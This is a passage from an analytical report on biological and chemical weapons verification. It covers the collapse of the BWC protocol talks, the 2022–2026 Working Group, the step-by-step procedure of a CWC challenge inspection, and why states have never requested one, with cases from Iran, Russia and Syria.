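The critics of export controls had different motives, which Ward tends not to distinguish. He suspects that Iran wanted equipment for its own weapons programme and that the four leading countries also hoped to discredit nuclear export controls. Tucker argues that many of the others faced no immediate threat from biological weapons and judged the protocol mainly by its economic benefits. On either account, inspections mattered less to these countries than their other aims. In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement proposed that the inspectorate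 cut its random visits, to zero if necessary, in any year when requests for technical help exceeded the plan.

Tóth's text took little from this agenda. According to Rosenberg, its export provisions were only guidelines that each state could apply as it saw fit, so the American complaint that the protocol threatened export controls was a distraction. She is right about the text, but nobody had accepted it yet, and Iran was warning that there would be no protocol without a solution on trade. *The Limits of Modest Progress*, published by the Arms Control Association, argues that the hard-line non-aligned states were no keener on a protocol than the United States was, and American reluctance let them avoid saying so.

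### The European governments

The European Union wanted to carry over as much of the CWC as it could, with broad declarations, random visits to check them, strong investigations and a large inspectorate. Britain led the supporters of random visits, who included Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa. Their best argument was that without such visits, the only inspections would be investigations of alleged violations, which states would hesitate to request because a request amounts to a public accusation. Inspectors would then have little to do and would lose their skills. The prediction that states would hesitate has since held true under the CWC, where challenge inspections have gone unused.

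The United States and Japan replied that a reasonably sophisticated cheat could misuse a declared plant without inspectors noticing. The two sides also disagreed about where visits should take place. Sweden suggested 50 random visits a year, ten for each of five regional groups. The non-aligned states called equal quotas discriminatory and wanted the number of visits to depend on how many facilities each country had declared, which would have sent most inspectors to the West.

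European governments also had secrets to protect. Britain has a large drug industry and a biodefence laboratory at Porton Down, yet it argued for more inspections than Washington would accept. Rosenberg adds that European drug companies, many of them branches of the same multinationals as the American ones, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. However, *The BWC and Industry*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, lists a joint position paper that European, American and Japanese industry groups issued in July 2001, so by the end they had at least some common ground.

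### How much the drug industry influenced the outcome

On the day he rejected the text, Mahley told reporters it was "incorrect" to say that drug industry lobbying had decided the matter. He said all the agencies concerned had judged whether the protocol would meet American security aims "at an acceptable cost to the United States" (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

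He was mostly right. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments had pushed for light inspections from the beginning, while the National Security Council staff in the White House wanted stronger ones. The two sides blocked each other for three years, and American negotiators in Geneva had no agreed position to put forward. When cabinet members settled on a compromise in January 1998, nobody had consulted PhRMA, which criticised the result. Its complaint that officials were leaving it out suggests that the industry did not control the policy.

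Contrary to the usual account, Rosenberg maintains that officials encouraged companies to criticise the protocol and then used their objections to hide concerns the government did not want to discuss. The secret biodefence projects make this plausible, but she gives no example of an official doing it.

Industry did have an indirect effect, mainly through its demand for managed access. Under the CWC's version, a plant manager may turn off computers, lock up documents and cover equipment, but the host must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in some other way. PhRMA wanted the company to make the final decision on what was proprietary, which leaves inspectors with little recourse if the other evidence is poor. American negotiators pressed for similar limits and got many of them. The limits made inspectors less likely to find anything during visits, which allowed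 sceptical officials to argue that the visits were not worth having.

Even so, most of the responsibility lies with the government. Companies can be expected to resist inspections that cost them money, and officials have to decide when national security justifies the cost. Officials mishandled the Pfizer visit, took years to form a position and shut the industry out of their talks about it. Defence and intelligence agencies would have had reason to oppose the protocol even if no drug company had objected.

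### Why chemical companies helped to write their treaty

The American chemical industry had reacted very differently to a similar prospect. In 1978, fourteen years before the CWC was finished, the American delegation invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it. Trade associations in Western Europe, Japan and Australia also advised their governments. The companies helped write the rules on managed access and confidentiality, and opened plants for trial inspections while diplomats could still change the text. The American association eventually gave the treaty its "unqualified support", which Tucker considers crucial to the Senate's approval in 1997.

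One possible explanation is that chemical secrets are easier to protect. Roger Majak, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the 2000 hearing that companies had already published much of what was known about chemical production. The remaining secrets were often particular catalysts or techniques, which a plant could keep out of sight. Inspectors could also compare the materials entering a chemical plant with the products leaving it. That comparison does not work in a biological plant because microbes grow, so inspectors would be tempted to take samples instead, which Majak said was "out of the question".

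By then chemical companies had some experience with inspections. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, interviewed the first seven American companies to host CWC inspections. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. The inspections cost each company between about $6,000 and $107,000, though the companies counted costs differently. Seven is a small sample, and the companies had considerable help from the Commerce Department. PhRMA declined to appear at the hearing.

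Trade gave chemical companies another reason to cooperate. The CWC restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the American association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. The biological protocol contained no comparable penalty, so drug companies lost nothing when it failed. The trade penalty helps to explain why the chemical industry lobbied so hard in 1997, but not why companies were already helping in 1978, when nobody knew what the treaty would say about trade.

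Early involvement seems to have mattered most. European drug companies had the same kinds of secrets as American ones and no more to gain from trade, but they cooperated more readily with governments that had involved them early. U.S. officials ran a trial visit at a vaccine plant in October 1995, and Congress ordered more trials, but the United States never submitted an official report of any trial to the negotiations. For many American companies, Pfizer's experience remained the best-known example of a visit. Even with earlier involvement, the nature of their secrets would have led them to ask for tighter rules than chemical companies did. With only two industries to compare, nobody can measure how much each factor contributed.

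A later project suggests that the American companies could have been persuaded. In 2004 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published a plan designed by drug and biotechnology experts for monitoring compliance with the BWC at industrial sites. CSIS presented the chemical industry's work on the CWC as the experts' model. By then the protocol negotiations had ended, so the experts could no longer advise the negotiators.

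### The Working Group from 2022 to December 2026

For two decades BWC members avoided the subject of verification. The Obama administration, which took office in 2009, largely kept the American position, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that the worries about biodefence and drug companies' secrets had apparently not changed. Members returned to verification in the Working Group, which a review conference created in December 2022. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years to cover verification and six other subjects, including trade and scientific cooperation.

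In September 2025, President Trump surprised other BWC members by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this as a meaningful change in rhetoric after decades of tepid and ambiguous American statements. The magazine Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman called the idea brilliant.

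AI could help with part of the work. A system that compared trade records, scientific papers and satellite images with states' declarations might have spotted Iraq's imports of growth medium much sooner. But it would need records that governments and companies keep confidential, and somebody would still have to visit the plant and ask where the medium went. States would also have to agree on who builds the system and what data it uses. The proposal has had little visible effect in Geneva so far. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a day-by-day account of the August 2026 session, mentions no American text for such a system.

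The American delegation has instead kept to older positions. Members agree that the review conference due in 2027 should set up a new group on compliance and verification. In February the United States wanted that group to consider only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations objected, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). Some wanted verification to cover "all provisions", which would let them raise Article X and the dispute over trade. In August the United States also questioned a reference to "legally-binding" measures. Some other states insist that a verification system can work only if it is binding.

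The August session settled more than many delegates had expected on its first day. By the end they had agreed on almost all the wording about what the verification group may discuss, and on a section about voluntary reports. Members had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally. The remainder includes some of the hardest subjects:

- how far the report should criticise trade restrictions and sanctions
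- whether donors that are not members, such as the European Union, may pay into a fund for developing countries, which the United States opposed
- how much power the annual meeting of members should have
- whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus

The agreed passages are also provisional, because any state can withdraw its consent if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

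Of the disputes that divided countries in 2001, the one over export controls has changed least. Importing countries still want a way to challenge export refusals, while exporting countries still insist on deciding for themselves. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) attributes the slow progress to "just a few delegations". Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, and the United States has also objected on verification and funding. Biodefence also still causes suspicion. Russia is pressing for proposals on declaring military laboratories abroad, an issue it has long raised against the United States.

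Drug companies' secrets hardly figure in the 2026 disputes, mainly because nobody is negotiating the details of visits. The issue would very likely return once those negotiations began. If the December session succeeds, members will start another round of verification talks in 2027, which will have to settle again who may enter a vaccine plant and what its owner may conceal.

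## How a chemical weapons challenge inspection works, hour by hour

The negotiators of the CWC settled both of those questions for chemical sites in 1992. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) gives every member the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*) sets the timetable, often to the hour. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how one would go comes from exercises. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes in detail a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries talked through an invented case.

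### The request

A member may not refuse a challenge inspection of any place on its territory or under its control. Only another member can request one. The OPCW's own staff cannot start an investigation, as its head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

Article IX encourages the accuser to ask the other state for clarification before requesting a challenge inspection, but does not require it. The accuser can ask directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, and the other state then has ten days to answer. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia such a request in March 2026. Russia replied eight days later and France wrote again in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). However, a request reveals what the accuser suspects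 and gives a state with something to hide time to remove it.

A request for a challenge inspection goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the state to be inspected, the inspectors' point of entry, and the accuser's proposed observer. It must also describe the size and type of the site, explain which rules the state may be breaking and how, and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

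The treaty doesn't say how strong the information behind an inspection request has to be. The experts at Tucker's workshop thought a request could rest on evidence far short of proof and need not reveal its sources. They expected anything sent to the Council to leak, so the accusing country would probably rely on press reports and other public material where it could. The inspectors would need more precise information, given privately, to know where to look.

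The accuser can withhold the exact location at first, as long as it supplies it in time for the Director-General to tell the suspected state 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The delay preserves only a little surprise, because the suspected state will probably hear about the request from somebody on the Council and, if it is guilty, already knows which site to clean.

### The Council's 12 hours

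The Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Weak evidence is not a ground for stopping an inspection, although members could presumably call a very weak request frivolous.

Blocking the inspection takes 31 votes, three quarters of all 41 Council members, even though the accuser and the accused may not vote. A delegation that abstains or misses the meeting therefore helps the accuser. The inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to block it, and the accuser and the accused make up two of those 11 if both are on the Council. Tucker notes that many delegates were based in Brussels and might not reach The Hague, or get instructions from home, in time. If the Council does not meet, the inspection still goes ahead.

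The Director-General assembles the team from the OPCW's own inspectors while the Council deliberates. No member may be a citizen of either state involved. The treaty calls for the smallest team that can do the job but sets no maximum size.

### From notice to the gate

The Director-General must send the accused state the request and the site's location at least 12 hours before the team lands. This period is separate from the Council's 12 hours, and the two can overlap. Part X then sets these deadlines for an undeclared site.

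| Hours after notice | Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | The team lands (12 hours is the shortest notice; it can be longer) |
| 24 | 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | 24 | The host accepts the accuser's perimeter or proposes another |
| 48 | 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and begins watching the exits |
| 120 | 108 | The host lets the team inside |
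| 204 | 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

With the shortest notice, a host can thus keep inspectors out for five days, and the whole inspection can take eight and a half.

Much of the delay comes from arguing over the perimeter, the line around the area that the inspectors will examine. The accuser must draw it at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it must propose an alternative that contains the whole requested area and stays close to it. The host can therefore only enlarge the site. A larger site can benefit the host because it keeps waiting inspectors further from the sensitive building and gives staff more places to hide whatever they have carried out of it.

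If the two sides still disagree, the host takes the team to its own proposed line within 36 hours of arrival. They then have another 72 hours to negotiate there before the host's line becomes final. The two periods add up to the 108-hour limit on access.

During this time the main safeguard is monitoring the exits. At first the host does this alone, with traffic logs, photographs or video. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this arrangement "utterly lacking in credibility". Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they log and photograph the traffic themselves and may examine departing vehicles, within limits they negotiate with the host. They can also take air, soil, wipe and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

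Inspectors may not search people or departing private cars. During one trial at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums, and any of the cars could have contained documents. For up to 48 hours after notice, a guilty state's own officials may be the only people watching the gates. The state could use that time to remove drums by lorry, though residue in soil and pipework is harder to remove.

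At most declared sites, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours. The host can take four times as long at an undeclared site. Officials can have legitimate uses for the extra time, since they may never have dealt with the place before and have to find out who owns it, obtain a map and protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. American officials also need a criminal warrant if a private owner refuses entry.

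People disagree about whether an honest host may use all 108 hours before giving access. Tucker reports that the US Department of Defense considered this an absolute right. The treaty's wording favours the opposite view, since the host must give access "as soon as possible" and 108 hours is the outer limit. But nobody at the gate can force the host to give access sooner.

### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, inspectors must negotiate with the host over which places they enter, which samples they take and which records they read, under a procedure called managed access. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may take account of constitutional rules on searches and property, and it may protect national security. It may not use these rights to conceal a violation. That last rule is hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to see what the host withheld to know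 whether it was concealing a violation.

The simplest ways for the host to protect secrets are to put away papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. Inspectors can still see a covered object's size and outline, and the host can lift part of the cover or let them look into a room from the doorway. But they can learn nothing from a blank screen, and in 2002 the OPCW did not recruit specialists in examining computers. That gap would matter far more in a data centre than in a chemical plant.

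Another method limits what inspectors learn from a sample. They use a portable laboratory to separate a mixture into its compounds, break the molecules into charged fragments and compare the pattern of fragments with a library of known chemicals. Because a full result could reveal a company's recipe, the host can restrict the analysis to whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three lists, known as schedules, or the substances they break down into. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with few or no peaceful uses.

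The OPCW enforced this restriction with "blinding" software, which had five levels. At the strictest level, the analyst saw only a yes or no for whether a Schedule 1 chemical was present. Tucker points out that the analyst then couldn't tell whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine was working. A new nerve agent that was not on the schedules would have come up as "no". The workshop preferred to run the full analysis with the host's staff in the room. That would give much better evidence, but the inspectors would still see the compounds, which a company with a secret recipe fears.

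Where a site has many similar rooms or buildings, the host can let inspectors choose a certain number at random. This works well for a row of identical storage bunkers, because the host cannot know in advance which ones to empty. It works poorly for a laboratory where each room has a different purpose. In exceptional cases the host can admit a single inspector to a sensitive area, such as a pilot plant, while the others wait outside.

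A host that restricts access must still make every reasonable effort to address the concern another way. A company that won't uncover a reactor might offer a sample from its drain, or records of what went in and what came out. The inspectors can reject an offer they find inadequate, but they can't open a locked room. They can record the refusal in their report, which must assess how far the host cooperated.

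British trials suggest that managed access can protect secrets even at highly secret sites. John Walker of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office told the workshop that owners could provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. The trials took place at British government sites and concentrated on protecting secrets, so they are weaker evidence on whether inspectors would find a hidden weapon. Workshop participants thought managed access offered inspectors few benefits and that heavy use of it made inspectors suspicious, so an honest host with a lot to protect may look guilty.

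### The observer and the reports

The accusing state may send an observer, from its own government or a third country. The host should normally accept the observer. It can refuse, but the final report will mention the refusal. The observer sees only what the host allows, can stay in touch with the accuser's embassy throughout, and may make recommendations that the inspectors are free to ignore. The workshop also expected the observer to give the inspectors, in confidence, details the accuser had left out of its request.

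Hosts have reason to be wary of the observer, who is not under the same duty of secrecy as the inspectors. In one British mock inspection, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

The inspection itself lasts at most 84 consecutive hours, nights included. Tucker describes a rota in which each inspector spends eight hours inspecting, eight writing up and doing support work, and eight resting. In a team of 30, only about ten would be inspecting at any moment, and someone has to watch the gates day and night.

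The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their normal workplace. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, so that it can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days, according to FAS's copy of Part X, and goes to every member state. The inspectors report only facts, and the Council considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so. If the requesting state did abuse that right, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

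### What happens to confidential data

OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a separate part of the treaty, governs what inspectors may take away and whom they may tell. Inspectors may ask only for what their task requires and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Information becomes confidential if the state it came from says so, or if the Director-General thinks a leak could cause damage. Especially sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. OPCW staff may see confidential material only if they need it for their work. OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) explains that the level of protection depends partly on how much a leak could hurt a commercial firm and how much it could help somebody else.

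Every staff member signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids disclosure after a person leaves, with no time limit. A state normally gets at least 30 days' notice before a particular employee is cleared to see its information.

If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate promptly and discipline any staff who broke the rules. In serious cases, the Director-General can also waive their immunity, which exposes them to prosecution in a national court. A special commission deals with disputes between a state and the OPCW.

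The annex offers much less to a company whose secret has leaked. It provides for complaints from states, so the company has to persuade its government to act, and it exempts the OPCW from liability for anything its staff disclose. The threat of prosecution probably deters inspectors, but it would not have satisfied the American drug companies, because these penalties would not restore the value of a stolen strain.

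### An inspection at an invented plant

Thomas Cataldo of the US Department of Defense wrote the workshop's scenario. It takes place at Chamberlain, a state-owned complex of about 50 buildings in an imaginary country, D.I.R.E. Chamberlain makes farm chemicals, and D.I.R.E. has declared none of the plants there. The United States suspects that Chamberlain also makes chemical weapons. An American doctor has met a worker who spoke of "gas warfare agents". In an intercepted call, two managers argued about a shortage of ingredients, including one used in nerve agents, for a defence ministry order. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

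The request arrives in The Hague at 7.45 on a Monday morning, and the Council lacks the votes to block it. D.I.R.E. receives notice at 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Four inspectors land that afternoon, but the other 26 can't get airline seats until Wednesday, and D.I.R.E. keeps the first four at an airport hotel until everyone has arrived and its officials have examined the equipment. The team reaches the site early on Thursday. The two sides have already agreed on a perimeter, but D.I.R.E. insists on its full 108 hours and opens the gates at 5 a.m. on Sunday, almost six days after the request.

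On Monday the inspectors discover that the workers have orders to stay at home. D.I.R.E. says this gives the inspectors more freedom of movement, but it also leaves them nobody to interview except the manager, and the keys to several buildings are hard to find. On Tuesday they may enter five of the research laboratory's 15 rooms. They pick the five at random, and all are empty. On the way out the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it, but the officials refuse because it was not among the rooms selected.

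If D.I.R.E. had done all its forbidden work in one of those rooms, five random picks would have had a one in three chance of including it. If it had spread the work over three rooms, the chance of picking at least one of them would have been about 74 per cent. Even then, the inspectors might have seen only a bench cleared the week before. Several participants thought the team should have insisted on walking through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms to search.

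On Wednesday, the last day, the inspectors ask to sample some drums that seem to contain chemical waste. D.I.R.E. offers water from the waste-treatment plant instead and demands blinding software. The analysis finds no Schedule 1 chemicals. This result is weak evidence of innocence, because the plant also treats waste from other factories in the area, and that waste would dilute any trace. The inspectors also asked too late. The OPCW estimated that a team could analyse only five to seven samples on site, and that it should collect them at least 48 hours before the end of the inspection to be sure of the results before leaving. At Chamberlain, that meant by Monday afternoon.

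The inspectors could report whether the buildings they entered had equipment suited to farm chemicals. They could also report that one set of water samples contained no listed agent, and that D.I.R.E. had refused them access to a room and some drums. They couldn't say what was in the room or the drums, or whether production had stopped the day the request arrived. An innocent government with an unrelated secret in its laboratory might have behaved the same way. In the scenario, D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister tells the Council that the inspectors found nothing and demands compensation.

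Purchase records might have taken the inspectors further. Suppose the invoices showed that Chamberlain bought 500 tonnes of the suspect ingredient in a year, but its production records accounted for only 470. The inspectors could prove that 30 tonnes were missing, much as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium, but not where the material went, since theft, spills or careless bookkeeping might also explain the gap. UNSCOM had years to press the Iraqis about such a discrepancy, while a challenge inspection team has three and a half days.

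Sarin in an undeclared farm-chemicals plant has virtually no innocent explanation, so one positive sample from the drums would have been close to proof of a violation, while a negative sample would have cleared only the drum it came from. Challenge inspections have this asymmetry even when the host cooperates. Tucker considers a "smoking gun" such as a positive sample unlikely, and thinks inspectors are more likely to return with a pattern of discrepancies that points strongly to a violation.

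### What the exercises have shown

By 2002 at least eight countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, had run trial challenge inspections, all with teams of about ten people. A large complex like Chamberlain might need 30, and the trials had not tested whether the OPCW could transport, house and coordinate that many at short notice. In the Brazilian trial, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 per cent of what they heard. The briefings at American military sites were among the least informative that inspectors received, apparently on purpose.

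The OPCW has since done a good deal of its own training. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2020), it held two workshops on challenge inspections in 2019 with British help, along with a table-top exercise, in which staff work through a scenario around a table. It had also practised deploying at short notice in 2017 and 2018, though those exercises simulated a request for emergency assistance. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists a workshop for 16 people and an introductory course for 11. In May 2025, 13 inspectors went to Slovakia to practise reconnaissance and sampling with real toxic agents, in scenarios that included challenge inspections.

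The OPCW concludes from this that it has maintained its readiness. The claim is plausible for the technical work, especially as its staff have also carried out real missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. But its updates give the number of courses and participants without results, such as how quickly a team deployed or what it missed, and none of the real missions followed the challenge inspection timetable.

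The arrangements that all 193 member states are supposed to have made in advance are in worse shape.

| States that had made the arrangement | May 2020 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas for inspectors, or no visa needed | 135 | 144 |
| Points of entry designated | 144 | 142 |
| Permanent clearance number for unscheduled flights | 24 | 51 |
| Radio frequencies for inspectors, or a quick way to get them | 76 | 86 |

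Delays with visas and flights could do more harm than they appear to. The 108-hour limit starts only when the team lands, so a state that is slow to issue visas gains extra days. The OPCW also has no aircraft of its own, and in 2025 it was still asking members for agreements to provide them at short notice.

The OPCW also loses inspectors just as they become experienced, because it limits their service to seven years. By 2020 it was finding fewer and fewer candidates who had worked with chemical weapons. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW says this has noticeably improved its preparations.

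## Why no state has ever requested a challenge inspection

In July 2025 the OPCW confirmed that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. No member had used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating a reported attack either.

In 2026, evidence from Sudan gave members a strong reason to request the first challenge inspection. In September the Washington Post described documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and to two sites linked to making and testing them. More than two dozen intelligence officials, weapons inspectors and human rights experts found the material credible but cautioned that only access to the sites, witnesses and physical evidence could settle the question, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

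A challenge inspection is meant to provide that kind of access. Yet when members met in The Hague in late November, some had asked for clarification, but there was still no sign that any had requested an inspection. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that the OPCW had offered to help Sudan look into the reports. Sudan's authorities deny using chemical weapons.

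### The American accusations against Iran

Iran joined the CWC in 1997, about a decade after Iraq had attacked its soldiers and civilians with mustard gas and nerve agents. It admitted that it had started a weapons programme late in the Iran-Iraq War and said it had since ended it. American officials did not believe the programme had ended. At the treaty's first review conference, in 2003, they said that Iran was still seeking chemicals and production technology abroad.

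In November 2018 the American ambassador told OPCW members that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs and maintained a programme to obtain banned munitions (The Algemeiner, *US Ambassador*, 2018). *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) reports that Israel and several Western governments share the American view that Iran has long had an illicit programme. Several groups also allege that Iran may have used poisonous chemicals on protesters in January 2026. Iran has denied violating the treaty.

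The United States could have requested a challenge inspection at any time in these years but never did. A bomb-filling plant would be a fairly good target, because soil and pipes can hold residue for a long time. But the accuser has to name a site, and American officials may have inferred from old Iranian munitions found in Libya in 2011 that the plant existed, without ever learning where it was.

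### Retaliation, wrong accusations and secret sources

A state that requests an inspection may receive one in return, and the United States has a great deal of secret military chemistry to protect. There is some evidence of retaliation at the milder stage of requesting clarification. In 2021, 45 states put questions to Russia about the nerve agent poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with its own questions, including one about chemical traces on a water bottle that one of Navalny's colleagues had bought at an airport. The Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* concludes that the two sides disagreed on the basic facts.

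Those counter-questions did not deter Navalny's defenders for long. In March 2026 five European states sent Russia questions about him, which Britain raised again in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Answering a letter is much easier than admitting inspectors to a defence laboratory, so these questions are weak evidence about how governments would weigh an inspection. Fear of retaliation probably explains some of Washington's restraint. It explains little about the many members that have no secret chemical work to protect, although most of them also lack the intelligence needed to accuse anyone.

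A wrong accusation can also cause diplomatic damage, as the United States learned in 1993, a few months after the CWC opened for signature. American intelligence reported that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, until Saudi officials searched it at the port of Dammam with American advisers present and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and the affair became a lasting grievance in China.

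The Yinhe search closely parallels a challenge inspection that finds nothing, although it did not follow the CWC's procedures. The treaty's penalty for abuse, a share of the inspection's cost, is trivial compared with the damage to the accuser's credibility. False American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 made the problem worse by making any later accusation harder to believe. If inspectors went to the wrong building in Iran, its government could present their report as proof of innocence.

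Governments also hesitate to expose their intelligence sources. In November 2026 the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, asked members with information about Sudan to share it with her staff, so some governments are probably holding material back. But concern about sources can't be the whole explanation in Sudan, because the Washington Post said that Middle Eastern security officials had given it documents, which contained a good deal of evidence.

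Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for Britain's conduct after the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. An assassin used a Novichok nerve agent that nearly killed the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and later killed a British woman. That April, Britain's national security adviser published a letter naming a Russian institute at Shikhany as a likely site of Novichok development. Although the location was now public, Britain did not ask to inspect it. Britain may well have doubted that inspectors would find anything, because an assassination needs only a tiny quantity of agent and Russia would have had days to clean a laboratory.

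Britain also had an easier option. It invited OPCW experts to take their own samples in Salisbury, and they confirmed which chemical the attackers had used. Germany did the same after Navalny's poisoning. A government can request this help on its own territory without the suspect's consent. Experts can identify the poison from these visits but cannot determine where it was made.

### The American exemptions

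The United States weakened its position as an accuser when it passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. It also forbids sending samples collected during an inspection to a laboratory outside the country.

The CWC contains no such right of refusal, even under managed access, and members may not attach reservations to its articles. A president who turned an inspection team away would therefore violate the treaty. The inspectors would have no remedy in an American court, because American judges apply a later act of Congress over a treaty when the two conflict.

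The rule on samples could cause trouble even if the president admitted the team. The OPCW normally confirms an important result by sending parts of the same sample to at least two laboratories from its approved network. The network includes American laboratories, so the tests could still take place. But other countries would have to accept a negative result about the United States from laboratories on American territory, some of which the US government owns.

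The American exemption does some damage even though no president has had to use it against a challenge inspection. If the United States asked to inspect a military site in Iran, Iranian officials could cite the American law and claim the same privilege. The exemption ought to make the United States more willing to accuse others because it reduces the risk of retaliation, but it also gives the accused a good excuse to refuse. Any country can add a similar exemption to its own law in a few lines, and the treaty has no way to prevent this in advance.

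### How investigators worked in Syria

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, weeks after sarin rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia brokered Syria's accession instead. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries removed and destroyed the chemicals, mostly in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of the facilities, but attacks with chlorine and sarin continued.

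*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) starts with one of these attacks, in April 2018, when a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people in the rebel-held town of Douma. No government requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW and the United Nations had instead set up a series of special missions, each with a different task.

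| Mission | Years | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's team | 2013 | Whether an attack had used chemical weapons, but not who was responsible |
| OPCW Declaration Assessment Team | 2014–2025 | Whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | From 2014 | Whether an attack had used toxic chemicals, but not who was responsible |
| OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015–2017 | Who was responsible for confirmed attacks |
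| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | From 2018 | Who was responsible, in cases the joint mechanism had not decided |

In principle, members had little need to request a challenge inspection in Syria. The Executive Council's decision of September 2013 already required inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. A member could use this route without starting the treaty's inspection timetable or asking for a special vote.

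The missions established a good deal about the attacks. The joint mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks. But the investigators depended on security and local consent, and often worked from samples and witnesses outside the area. At Douma, they first reached the site two weeks after the attack.

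Russia protected Syria from the consequences. In 2013 the Security Council had threatened measures if Syria broke its obligations, but when Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. That autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint mechanism, which had just blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack, and the mechanism closed in November.

OPCW members, who have no veto, then voted in June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, describes what followed. The first report by the OPCW's new investigation team, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare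 the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose any others and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the OPCW.

A powerful ally can't easily keep inspectors out of a suspected state. Only Russia, China and Iran voted against the Council's decision in July 2020, and stopping a challenge inspection takes 31 votes. But the ally can veto any serious punishment in the UN Security Council after the inspectors report, so a government that expects a veto has less reason to risk requesting an inspection.

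### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the OPCW's teams return in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 places, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others.

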